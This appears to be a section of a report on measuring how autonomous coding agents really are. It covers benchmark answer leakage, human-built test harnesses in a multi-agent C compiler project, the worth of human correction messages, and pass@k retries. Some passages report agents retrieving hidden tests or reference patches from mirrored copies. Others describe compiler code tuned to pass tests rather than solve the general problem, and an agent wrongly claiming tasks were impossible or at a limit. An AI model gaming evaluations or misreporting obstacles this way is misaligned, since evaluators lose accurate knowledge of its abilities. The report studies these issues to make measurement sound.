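Task descriptions are the most difficult case because they have to be specific. Dan and colleagues told their engineers that if the hidden tests check a behavior, the description must state that behavior without saying how the reference solution produces it. In one task from the email program Tutanota, the description specified a change to the error handling around a call to `aes256Decrypt` inside a particular function. The engineers replaced this with a statement of which error the application should report when decryption fails, so the agent had to work out where to make the change.

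The same rule can require more information. In a task from the security scanner Vuls, the tests required an application to appear as `Sample`, but agents reasonably wrote `Sample.app`. No agent solved the task until the engineers added a sentence saying that the program should remove the `.app` ending. All five systems in the comparison then solved it. The added sentence describes the result the user wants, so it isn't a hint.

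To check that a rewritten description contained enough information, a second engineer implemented it without having seen the original task or the reference solution. The description went into the benchmark only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This check can't detect hints, because a description that gives away the whole solution would also pass. Someone also has to compare the description with the reference solution to find them.

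Two kinds of text are still hard to classify. The first is a suggested fix, which bug reports often include and a real maintainer would be glad to have. Evaluators can leave it in if they mark those tasks and also report the score without them. The second is an instruction that developers wrote after studying an agent's failures on the benchmark, such as "in Django tasks, look at the database code first". It names no task, but it contains information from the results. If the gain from such an instruction disappears on new tasks from the same projects, the instruction was a hint.

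### How to check a run

The first step is to compare the reference solution and hidden tests with everything the agent could read when it began: the full prompt, the tool descriptions, any notes saved from earlier runs, and every file the harness copied or created. Reading won't reveal encrypted answers like those in OB-1, so it's also worth running the harness on tasks its developers haven't seen. A sharp fall in its score on tasks of similar difficulty would be a reason to look further.

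Searching the transcripts can also show whether the agent found the reference patch. Good search terms are unusual names, comments and error messages that appear in the patch but not in the issue or the original code. If they show up in a web page or a command's output before the agent writes them, it retrieved them. If they appear first in the agent's own writing, it may have remembered them from training or arrived at them independently. Short fixes will often match the patch without any copying because there may be only one sensible way to write them.

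A small sample of transcripts isn't enough. If 5% of runs contain a copied fix, someone who reads 20 random runs has a 36% chance of seeing no copied fixes. NIST recommends using language models to search transcripts at scale for this reason. People should then read the flagged runs, because Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected many of the leak complaints.

The transcripts show whether the agent found an answer, but not whether it needed one. Rerunning all the tasks with the channel closed, and with the same model, prompt, harness and time limit, can show whether it did. Deleting only the later commits, as Cognition does, is better than erasing the whole history, because programmers use old commits to understand code. For the network, a list of permitted sites is safer than a list of blocked ones. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that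 blocks five GitHub addresses, and warns that the fixes may not be comprehensive. Jain mentions an agent that found hidden tests and the reference patch in a copy of the benchmark hosted elsewhere, which a block on GitHub alone might not stop. Dan and colleagues let the agent connect only to the model.

Results also vary between runs, so an evaluator should count changes in both directions. Counting only the new failures would overstate the loss. In another repair of SWE-Bench Pro that Dan and colleagues describe, closing the leaks turned 186 of a model's successes into failures and 15 of its failures into successes.

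Finally, the report should give both scores and say what the agent could reach in each case. The audit trail that Ganhotra wants would include leakage checks, and for Opus 4.8 one line could report 87.1% with the project's history and the web available and 73.0% with neither. The higher score may matter to a company whose bugs already have public fixes, but a company with private code should use the lower one. Even that may be too high, because closing the network doesn't remove fixes that the model memorized in training.

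## Count the tests and tools that people built around the agent

Cutting off an agent's network access keeps it from finding finished solutions online, but people can also help it by building tests and tools that show where its work is wrong. An agent that works alone for days needs some way to find out what to fix next, and if nobody is sending it messages, it usually finds out from a program that a person wrote.

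### How 16 agents built a C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 5, 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000 in model fees. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

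Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session as soon as the last one ended, with a standing prompt to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and carry on until the result was perfect. An agent claimed a piece by writing a small file to a shared folder, and the others chose something else. Carlini gave some agents a permanent job, such as removing duplicate code, but mostly let the agents decide what to do next.

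He writes that most of his own effort went into the environment around the agents. He lists this work openly:

- He found good compiler test suites, and wrote verifiers and build scripts so that the agents could try their compiler on real open-source programs.
- He watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them.
- Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added continuous integration, which automatically tests every change, and stricter rules to keep out changes that broke existing code.
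- He fitted the tests to the weaknesses of language models. They printed only a few lines, and a fast option ran 1% or 10% of them, because an agent left alone would spend hours running tests.
- When all the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, he built a new test harness around GCC, an established C compiler.

### How GCC divided one problem into many

The agents could easily work in parallel until they reached the kernel. A test suite has hundreds of independent tests, so each agent could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source project. But the kernel was a single huge job. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

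Carlini's solution relied on the fact that a compiler handles source files one at a time, and another program then joins the results. Files from two different compilers can therefore go into the same kernel. The method worked like this:

1. The harness chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC. Claude's compiler handled the rest.
2. It put the kernel together and checked whether it worked. If it did, the bug was not in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
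3. If the kernel failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the suspects.
4. The agent fixed the compiler for the files it had found. Other agents were working on other files, so they found different bugs.

If one of 64 files is bad, replacing half of the remaining suspects with GCC-compiled versions each time finds it in six builds. Without GCC, an agent would know only that the whole kernel didn't work. Some files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs also took delta debugging, another search technique.

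GCC showed the agents which kernel files their compiler got wrong, but they still had to find and fix the mistake in their own code. This was less help than Claude 2 got when researchers gave it the files to edit, but it came just when the agents had stopped making progress.

### What the compiler still needed from GCC

The finished compiler also still used GCC. A PC processor starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in it. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for this step. It also had no reliable assembler to turn its output into machine code or linker to join the pieces, and the demonstration video was made with GCC's.

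Carlini also reports that the compiler couldn't build every project and that, even with all its optimizations on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with GCC's optimizations off. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but wasn't fully successful, because new features and bug fixes often broke something else.

The agents later finished more of the work. According to the project's README, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the compiler now uses its own assembler and linker by default. PostgreSQL, a large database program, passes all 237 of its regression tests when built this way. GCC remains an option for the 16-bit code. But removing GCC from the default build doesn't change the fact that the agents had already used it to find their compiler's bugs when building the kernel.

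### Was it "without human intervention"?

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Carlini wrote that agent teams work "without active human intervention", and Anthropic's tagline for the post said the company had "(mostly) walked away". InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* qualifies the claim in its headline, but its text says the agents ran roughly 2,000 sessions without human intervention.

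InfoQ also quotes a critic who objected that an engineer had to "constantly redesign tests" and find workarounds when the agents got stuck. Fanatical Futurist's *16 Claude Code agents built a new C compiler for $20,000* (2026) adds that the price excludes Carlini's labor and the decades of work by engineers who wrote the test suites and reference compilers. If Carlini had spent 80 hours on the project at $150 an hour, his labor alone would have raised the cost from $20,000 to about $32,000.

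However, according to the README, Claude wrote all the code and documentation except one paragraph, and a person wrote test cases but "never interactively pair-programmed" with the model. Carlini disclosed his help in the same post as the result. Human teams also use test suites and study earlier compilers. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls it ridiculous to criticize the project for learning from earlier work, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang, another widely used C compiler.

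The defenders are right that no person wrote the compiler's code, but "without human intervention" is still too strong, as the critics say. A test that someone writes after watching the agents fail changes what the agents do next, just as a message would. The objection to the old test suites is weaker, because they existed before the project and any team writing a C compiler could use them. They do limit how far the result applies to other software, since most new projects start without thousands of ready-made tests or a finished program that does the same job.

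It's harder to say how much Carlini's help mattered. He doesn't give his hours or report a run without the added tools, and Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not released the prompts. The GCC harness was probably decisive for compiling Linux, because the agents were stuck without it. They had already reached the 99% pass rate on the test suite by then, so the harness can't explain that result, though some of Carlini's other tests may have contributed to it.

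Lattner reviewed the compiler's code and found a competent textbook design, the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. He called it real progress, but several choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than solving the general problem. He expected the compiler to do poorly on code unlike its test suite, and thought the project's list of reported bugs confirmed this. If he is right, whoever chose the tests also strongly influenced which programs the compiler can handle.

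Lattner also says that the code of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, was clearly in Claude's training data. Carlini called the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. The term normally means that the people writing the new program have never seen the original's code, so it doesn't fit if Lattner is right.

### The same job with the tests fixed in advance

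*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a similar task without anyone adding tools along the way. The agent writes a C compiler in Rust and receives more than 780 visible tests. It may use GCC only to assemble and link. Hidden tests bring the total to about 900, and the compiler must pass them all.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 778 of the 780 visible tests and then submitted its work with the last two still failing, so it got no credit. The run suggests that an agent can pass most of a compiler test suite without a person writing new tests in response to its mistakes. It isn't a controlled comparison with Carlini's project, because the model was newer, the benchmark's time limits were between 2 and 10 hours, and the compiler didn't have to build Linux.

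Agents are less good at writing the tests they need. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 analyze 526 failed runs across 10 tasks, and it labeled 524 of them as having weak checking by the agent. In one of those runs, the agent ran 34,212 checks of its own without a failure, but the official tests included cases that its checks had wrongly accepted. Because the label fits nearly every failure, it can't show which failures better tests would have prevented, and all the labels came from a single model. Still, a person who spots a mistake and writes the missing test is helping with something that agents often do badly.

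### What people prepare for MirrorCode

In *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), agents have to write a new version of an existing program without seeing the original's source code. They get a great deal of information, but all of it is in place before they start. Rein announced the first results on April 10, 2026, and Epoch AI and METR released the full benchmark that June.

According to Epoch AI, the agent can run the original program any number of times, with any input, and see the output. It also gets the documentation, a set of visible tests and a tool that scores its code on them, but no internet access. Together, the original program, the documentation and the tests are a precise specification, which someone starting a new product would rarely have.

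Human developers had already written the 25 original programs. The benchmark's creators assembled hundreds to thousands of tests for each from the programs' own test suites, real data and cases written with help from language models. They hid 34% of the tests on average, so that an agent couldn't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. They also score each solution on a separate system without the original program, so that a solution can't simply call it. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

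The best-known result is for gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, narrowly missing the benchmark's own standard. The models may also have seen the original code in training. Memorization probably isn't the main explanation, since the models rebuilt several programs with no sign of it and failed on some with signs of it, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

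Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the benchmark's 25 programs had at least one perfect run. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives an overall solve rate of 56% for Claude Opus 4.7, the leading model at the time.

The 19-day run in that headline cost $2,600, and Epoch AI says nobody intervened. Carlini's agents also worked for a long time with a reference program, but a person redesigned their tools when they got stuck. Agents in MirrorCode have to recover on their own, which makes it the better evidence of what agents can do unsupervised when they have a program to copy. However, The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks.

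### Fixed conditions and responsive tools

A tool that was finished before the run and works on any task is a condition of the test, because it will also be available for the next job. A tool that someone built in response to the agent's failures is an intervention, because the next job will have such a tool only if a person is again watching and knows what to build.

Applied to the C compiler project, the rule gives these results:

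| Tool | Why the agents had it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Restart loop and task claims | General setup for parallel agents | Condition |
| Existing compiler test suites | People had written them for other compilers | Disclosed help, if fixed before the run |
| New tests for observed mistakes | Carlini watched the agents fail | Intervention |
| Continuous integration | New features kept breaking old ones | Intervention |
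| GCC harness for the kernel | All the agents were stuck | Intervention |

Existing test suites don't fit fully into either category, because they were written in advance but work only for C compilers. The tests and original programs in MirrorCode are similar. All of these are human assistance, but an agent that succeeds with them can still count as unassisted if people finalized and disclosed them before the run. The claim of unassisted success then covers only jobs that come with similar material. MirrorCode can show that an agent can rebuild a program that it can run and test against, but not that it can build a program from an idea.

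The same tool can also count differently from one run to the next. Continuous integration is useful on almost any software project, but Carlini added it because his agents kept breaking things. If he started another project with it already in place, it would be a condition of that run. Tests that the agent writes for itself are always part of its own work.

Benchmark creators also revise their tasks in response to failures in trial runs. Desai and colleagues typically ran three trials of each candidate task, read the logs and fixed problems such as ambiguous instructions and unreliable tests. Those fixes are conditions because the team made them before the scored runs and every agent got the same version.

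Carlini could turn his project into an unassisted test by starting again with an empty folder and the final version of every tool, then leaving the tools unchanged. This would show whether the agents could build Linux again under those conditions. He could then give the same tools to an older model. Carlini found that Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. He doesn't say whether Opus 4.5 had the GCC harness, so some of the improvement with Opus 4.6 may have come from better tools.

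Someone checking a finished project needs a list of its tools, with the date of each, the failure that prompted it, the hours it took to build and the bugs it exposed. *TinyMonOS* (2026), which describes an operating system and compiler written by AI, comes close to recording the bugs each tool exposed. It links each of 127 defects to the check that found it, and 25 of them first appeared in a scripted test run.

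The hours matter because a person can change a project a great deal while sending the agent few messages. *CompCert4Lean* (2026), a study of agents moving a C compiler to another programming language, warns that the share of messages of each kind doesn't measure human working hours or expertise. A message log from Carlini's project might show almost no human help, even though he spent most of his effort on the tests and tools that guided the agents.

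## Measure what human messages during a run are worth

Messages that people send during a run are easier to find than the hours they spend on tests and tools, because the harness usually saves the messages. It is harder to work out how much the result depended on them, and their number and length are poor measures of that.

### A 20-step project with one message

Suppose a project has 20 steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake makes the project fail. Working alone, the agent completes 0.95²⁰ of its projects, or 36%. If someone checks every step and tells the agent when one is wrong, but not why, the agent repairs 40% of its mistakes. The chance that a step ends up right rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.97, and the agent completes 0.97²⁰ of its projects, or 54%.

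The agent makes 20 × 0.05 = 1 mistake per project on average, so the person sends about one short message per project. But they have to check all 20 steps to know when to send it, which takes more than three hours at 10 minutes a check.

This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but real projects differ in difficulty. If the agent gets every step right in half of the projects and 90% of steps right in the other half, its average is still 95%, but it finishes 56.1% of the projects alone and 64.5% with the messages. The gain is 8 points instead of 18, because half the projects never needed help. Steps also affect each other, and only an experiment can show the net effect. One mistake can cause others, which makes an early warning more valuable, but the warning matters less if the agent would have repaired the mistake during later work anyway.

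### What one failure message added in BOBA-Bench

Cuadron and Gupta's BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains of 20 requests each, provides such an experiment. They searched the histories of 140 Python projects for changes developers had made to code and tests together, and kept a change as a request if its new tests failed before it and passed after it. Language models wrote the description of each request, mainly from the tests, without seeing the developers' code. The developers' changes then had to pass every hidden test at every step, which confirms that each chain can be completed. No person has reviewed the descriptions yet, so some may leave out a detail that the tests require.

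An agent working alone isn't told that its requests form a chain. Over eight attempts per chain, completion rates ranged from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

In the assisted version, an agent that fails any of the first 19 requests sees its description again, along with the failure message, and gets one chance to repair it. The message doesn't identify the fault. The table compares one attempt per chain in each version:

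| Model | Chains completed alone | With failure messages | Chains where a passing test broke, alone → with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% → 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 27.5% → 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% → 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% → 42.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 31.1% → 34.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 37.1% → 45.7% |
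| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% → 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% → 47.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% → 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% → 50.0% |

The average rose from 51% to 59%, but the same message raised GLM-5.3's score by 22 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by about 1 point. For the three OpenAI models, the gains were too small to rule out chance. The help also changed the ranking: GPT-6 Astra beat GLM-5.3 by about 5 points when both worked alone but trailed it by about 15 when both got the messages. Readers therefore can't correct an assisted score by subtracting a standard amount, and comparing one company's assisted result with another's unassisted result could put the wrong model first.

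For every model, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke. The increases ranged from 3 to 9 percentage points, but only four of the ten were clearly larger than chance. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the breakage to the agent starting each repair in a new conversation, where it has to work out again how its own code works.

### Why a warning helps later steps

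Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether agents struggle with long projects because they write code that is hard to build on. They had agents start later requests in the chains from the developers' code, from agent code that had passed all the hidden tests, or from agent code with an undetected failure.

Most of the harm to agents' later work came from undetected mistakes rather than from building on agent-written code. When agents started from verified agent code instead of the developers' code, their success rate was 1 percentage point lower on average, and no model lost more than 3.6 points. After an undetected failure, the chance of failing the next request rose by 18 points on average, nearly tripling. Part of this increase arises because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, but agents still failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the developers'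 code.

A warning can therefore prevent failures in later steps as well as in the one it refers to. In a version of the experiment that kept each chain in one long conversation, GPT-6 Astra failed the next request 28.2% of the time after a mistake it hadn't repaired and 5.1% of the time after one it had. The 5.1% rate is close to its 4.3% failure rate on code that had been right from the start. The mistakes it repaired may have been milder, so the repairs may not account for the whole difference.

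Difficulty was also as uneven as in the second version of the 20-step calculation. On the first attempt, 16% of the chains were completed by all ten models and another 16% by none. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would have fallen into either group. This unevenness probably explains much of the difference between the 18 points in the simple calculation and the 8 points in the experiment.

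### More informative messages, and wrong ones

A person who runs the program can usually tell the agent more than "that's wrong". Cuadron and Gupta restored the code to its state at each failure and tried different messages. With a message that reported only the failure, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its failures in one round. When the message also named the failing tests, it repaired 44.5%. Sending the bare message up to four times raised the repair rate to only 28.8%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the corresponding figures were 12.6%, 37.1% and 14.4%. Anyone counting messages would rate four bare messages as more help than one that names the failing tests, although the single message led to many more repairs.

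People also raise false alarms. On a sample of 100 chains, GPT-6 Astra completed 49 alone and 64 with a checker that reported every failure and raised no false alarms. It still completed 64 when the checker also rejected one in ten correct steps, but only 53 when the checker rejected half of the correct steps. Most of the gain therefore came from the checker's ability to tell correct steps from failed ones.

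Another agent couldn't easily supply that judgment. When the ten models reviewed finished code, the lenient ones accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. A company that replaces its developer with a reviewing agent can't assume it will keep the gain without testing the agent.

Hidden tests checked the agent's work in these experiments and caught failures immediately. A busy developer would miss some failures or notice them several steps later, so a developer's warnings without an explanation would probably help less than the tests' warnings did. But a developer who explains what went wrong might help more.

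### Assisted evaluation: how much help is enough?

Instead of measuring what one type of message adds, evaluators can look for the least help that gets an agent to a target. The assisted evaluation that Feng and colleagues proposed does this with five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role:

1. The user starts as an observer, who can watch the agent and switch it off but can't guide it. An agent that reaches the target success rate here gets the highest level, 5.
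2. If it falls short, the user becomes an approver in the next round. They accept or reject actions and help with obstacles such as a missing password.
3. If that isn't enough, the user acts as a consultant, giving feedback and direction without doing any of the work.
4. Next, the user becomes a collaborator, who does some of the tasks and can take over the agent's.
5. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on demand.

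The evaluator assigns the level based on the user's log. Feng and colleagues suggest saving money by starting at the level where the agent seems to belong, then giving less help if the agent succeeds or more if it fails.

The BOBA-Bench results show what the first two rounds might look like. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 reach a 60% target alone. Claude Fable 5, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash reach it with the failure message, which is much like an approver's rejection. The other five models would need more help. But Claude Opus 5 clears the target by less than a percentage point, so another run could put it a level lower. An evaluator should therefore report the success rate at each level as well as the level.

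Feng and colleagues also give a safety reason for testing agents with human help. An agent that fails a dangerous task alone but succeeds after one simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs no approval, and a test without help would miss that risk.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, it describes a user on standby who helps when the agent asks, but an agent that doesn't know it has made a mistake won't ask. The user should therefore be allowed to object without being asked, and the log should separate requested help from unrequested help. Second, each new round is also another attempt, and some attempts succeed by luck. To measure what the help added, the evaluator can repeat the earlier round without it and compare the two results.

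### How often developers correct agents

In real sessions, users intervene far more often than coding agents ask for help. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns.

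If you count only interruptions, you find human correction in about one turn in 22. Messages sent after the agent stops are also interventions, and including them raises this to one turn in two.

In 41.1% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines that the developer saved to the project, and users still pushed back at a similar rate, after almost half of its turns. "AI wrote 99% of the code" can therefore be true of a project in which a person corrected the agent throughout. Developers saved only 59.4% of the code that agents produced.

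These developers volunteered to share their logs, so they may not be typical, and some of their objections were probably about taste. A language model labeled the pushback, after the researchers had compared several models' labels with human labels. The rate could be several points off, but the gap between 3% and 50% is too large for that to matter much.

Anthropic found a different balance in its study of Claude Code, where the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Baumann and colleagues also noticed the discrepancy. The two studies covered different users and periods, and neither study establishes how often agents ask in general. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 12% of cases it needed a password or other access.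 A log should record what the person answered, because choosing the approach might decide whether the project works, while supplying a password gives the agent no help with the programming.

Anthropic's study also shows that experienced users help less than newer ones if approvals count as help, but more if interruptions do. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of their sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

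### Why fewer interventions can mean more work

The number of interventions is the easiest measure to collect. The fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session among Anthropic's staff is encouraging, but the figure depends on how much work a session covers. If a team used to finish a project in one session and now takes two, the total for the project rises from 5.4 to 6.6. The count also leaves out the time people spend watching. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. A developer who watches for half an hour and sends one correction has made one intervention, the same as someone who glances at the screen and types "OK".

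People can also do the work themselves without sending a message. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) found no human intervention in 58% of the pull requests opened by the coding agent Copilot. Among those that developers merged, 62% had no extra commits from the developer. In the other 38%, someone had added their own changes, and a count of messages would miss that work.

Comparing human messages with agent actions is even more misleading. In *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (2026), a report on a ten-week project, the agent took 10,328 actions over 374 human turns, or 97% of the combined total. But of the 317 human turns that remained after duplicates and interruptions were removed, 57 corrected a mistake by the agent. The project took about 65 hours of active time, which works out to one remaining human turn roughly every 12 minutes.

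Human minutes are better for estimating cost. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. Because active human time was fixed, participants couldn't improve their results by putting in more hours.

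The 1.8 figure compares one human-AI team with another, so it doesn't measure how much the people contributed to either. Measuring that would require each model to attempt the same script with no human time and the same computing budget. If Fable 5 alone did as well as a participant working with it for eight hours, the person's contribution would be close to zero, however many minutes they had logged.

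Minutes are also hard to measure when people divide their attention. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that METR's measurements of time per task were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. If a developer watches three agents for an hour, the log could show 20 minutes or a full hour for each project. Reporting the total attended time and the number of agents at least shows how the time was shared.

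### Short messages that changed the direction

Counting a person's messages or minutes doesn't show what they contributed. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) draws on a full record of a project in which agents competed to predict how human cells respond when researchers turn down particular genes. The researcher in charge typed 302 messages over 34 days. Of these, 178 steered the work, and their median length was 10 words.

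On Day 5, the researcher pointed out that one of the six parts of the score had stayed at zero in every entry. Any error above a certain size scored zero, so the agents couldn't tell whether they were getting closer. They started tracking the error itself, and four days later they made the project's largest gain, 0.0448 points, about a third of the total improvement from 0.1041 to 0.2342. The agents did the technical work, but they had not treated the zero as a problem until the researcher mentioned it.

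The project depended on human help even though the agents worked for long stretches without messages. The longest stretch lasted about 21 hours, during which the agents combined four improvements that set a new best score the next day. It would be accurate to say that they worked productively for 21 hours without human input, but the overall result also depended on the steering before and after, and on two major updates that the harness's developers made to it. The count of 178 messages doesn't include those updates.

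Steering messages per 0.01 gained in score rose from about 11.5 early in the project to 19.1 at the end, so the drop in messages per day after the first ten days does not necessarily show growing autonomy. Later gains were smaller, and the researcher had to repeat some advice. They asked 14 times for idle processors to be put to use, including four times after one of the agents had built a tool for that purpose.

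Measuring the information in each message, for example by counting the facts that the agent couldn't have found for itself, works for a password or an unwritten requirement but misses some of the most useful help. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) examined 162 human messages from a project to speed up kernels, small programs where speed is critical. The agent claimed 126 times that something was impossible or at its limit. Every large improvement followed a question that either pointed the agent to a different part of the system or challenged its claim to have reached a limit, and none followed a message that supplied missing information. The agent already had the tools to make the measurements that led to these improvements, but had no reason to use them.

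A person who asks "are you sure?" may provide no facts but still gets the agent to continue when it would have stopped. If the same question would be useful on any project, developers can build it into the harness and test the agent that way. If a person chooses when to ask, or which part of the system to ask about, that choice is still human help.

*MatHarness* (2026), which describes agents for materials research, proposes separating one-time corrections that people turn into permanent rules or tools from the guidance that every new project needs. It treats only the guidance as the true measure of continuing autonomy. This is reasonable for predicting how much help the next similar project will need, but a claim about how a finished project succeeded should include both, because the project needed both. The virtual cell project shows why the one-time category needs checking. Simple rules,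 such as never resubmitting an old entry, worked after the researcher stated them once, but reminders were still needed after the processor tool was introduced.

The choice of measure depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Measure | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of interventions | Seeing how often the agent's course changed | Watching, direct edits and the importance of each message |
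| Human minutes | Estimating labor cost | Expertise, and attention split between agents |
| Information supplied | Finding facts the agent lacked | Questions and judgments that add no new facts |
| Change in success rate | Estimating what the help was worth | The labor behind the help |

### Rerun the project without the message

The closest measure of a message's worth is how much it changes the agent's success rate. To measure this, evaluators can save the agent's state just before the message arrives, restore it many times, and send the message in half of the runs while keeping everything else the same. Sending a neutral message such as "check your work and continue" in the other half would separate the value of the person's judgment from that of an extra turn.

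This takes many runs. If 7 of 10 runs succeed with the message and 3 of 10 without it, the estimated gain is 40 points, but the margin of error is also about 40 points. With 100 runs on each side, the margin would shrink to about 13 points. For long projects, it makes sense to test only the few messages that came just before a big improvement, and to report how they were chosen, since the most impressive cases will overstate what a typical message adds.

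Often there is no saved state, or rerunning a month of work would cost too much. The best remaining evidence is then a list of messages and what happened after each, like Wang and colleagues' list of the 10 interventions they judged most important. Such a list can show that a message came before a gain, but the gain might have come anyway. For example, their researcher asked for "genuinely novel ideas" on Day 22 and the score then improved, although most of the new methods the agents tried had failed.

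## Count retries and find out who chose the winning attempt

A person can improve an agent's results without sending it a message, by running it several times and keeping the attempt that worked. If an agent completes a task half the time, the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The log of the winning run would show no human help, because the retries and the choice between them happened outside that run.

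Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. In best-of-n selection, a system makes n attempts and a selector picks the one that counts. A selector that picks at random scores pass@1, and one that picks a successful attempt whenever there is one scores pass@n. Real selectors usually score between these two.

### How to calculate pass@k

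Running an agent exactly k times gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, so evaluators often make more attempts than that. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early coding model Codex, gives the standard formula. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only failures. If fewer than k attempts failed, there is no such group and the estimate is 1.

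If an agent makes five attempts, A to E, and only A and B succeed, we can estimate pass@2 by counting pairs of attempts. Three of the ten pairs (CD, CE and DE) contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Calculating 1 − 0.6² from the 40% success rate gives 64%. This method underestimates pass@2 on average because it includes pairs such as CC, where the same failed attempt comes up twice.

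In the pass@k formula, n has to count separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of test cases in a single submission as n. A patch that passes 9 of 10 tests has failed, but entering n = 10 and c = 9 gives a pass@2 of 100%.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of the pass@k estimates for its tasks, and the average pass@1 isn't enough to calculate it. If a benchmark has two tasks, one that the agent always solves and one that it never solves, its pass@1 and pass@8 are both 50%. Treating the 50% as the chance of success on every task would give a pass@8 of 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%.

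### What eight attempts added on BOBA-Bench

The same thing happened on BOBA-Bench, where Cuadron and Gupta found an average pass@1 of 51% and an average pass@8 of 71%. If every attempt had an independent 51% chance of success, pass@8 would have been 1 − 0.49⁸, or 99.7%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@1 of 66.7% and a pass@8 of 83.9%, but the same calculation predicts a pass@8 of over 99.9%.

The averages are consistent with an agent having no chance on 29% of the chains and succeeding 72% of the time on the rest, though difficulty surely varies more than that. An agent with a 5% chance of completing a chain would still fail eight times in a row about two times in three, so eight failures don't prove that it can't complete the chain. But retries help little when the agent keeps failing in the same place. Of the 44 chains that no model completed on its first attempt, 19 were still unfinished after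 all ten models had made eight attempts each.

Retries also changed the ranking. GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash on pass@1 (53.2% to 51.1%) but nearly 14 points behind on pass@8 (63.9% to 77.5%). Astra tended to complete the same chains each time, while GLM-5.3-Flash's successes were spread over more chains. The two are about equal for a single run, but a customer who can make eight attempts and recognize a correct one would do better with GLM-5.3-Flash.

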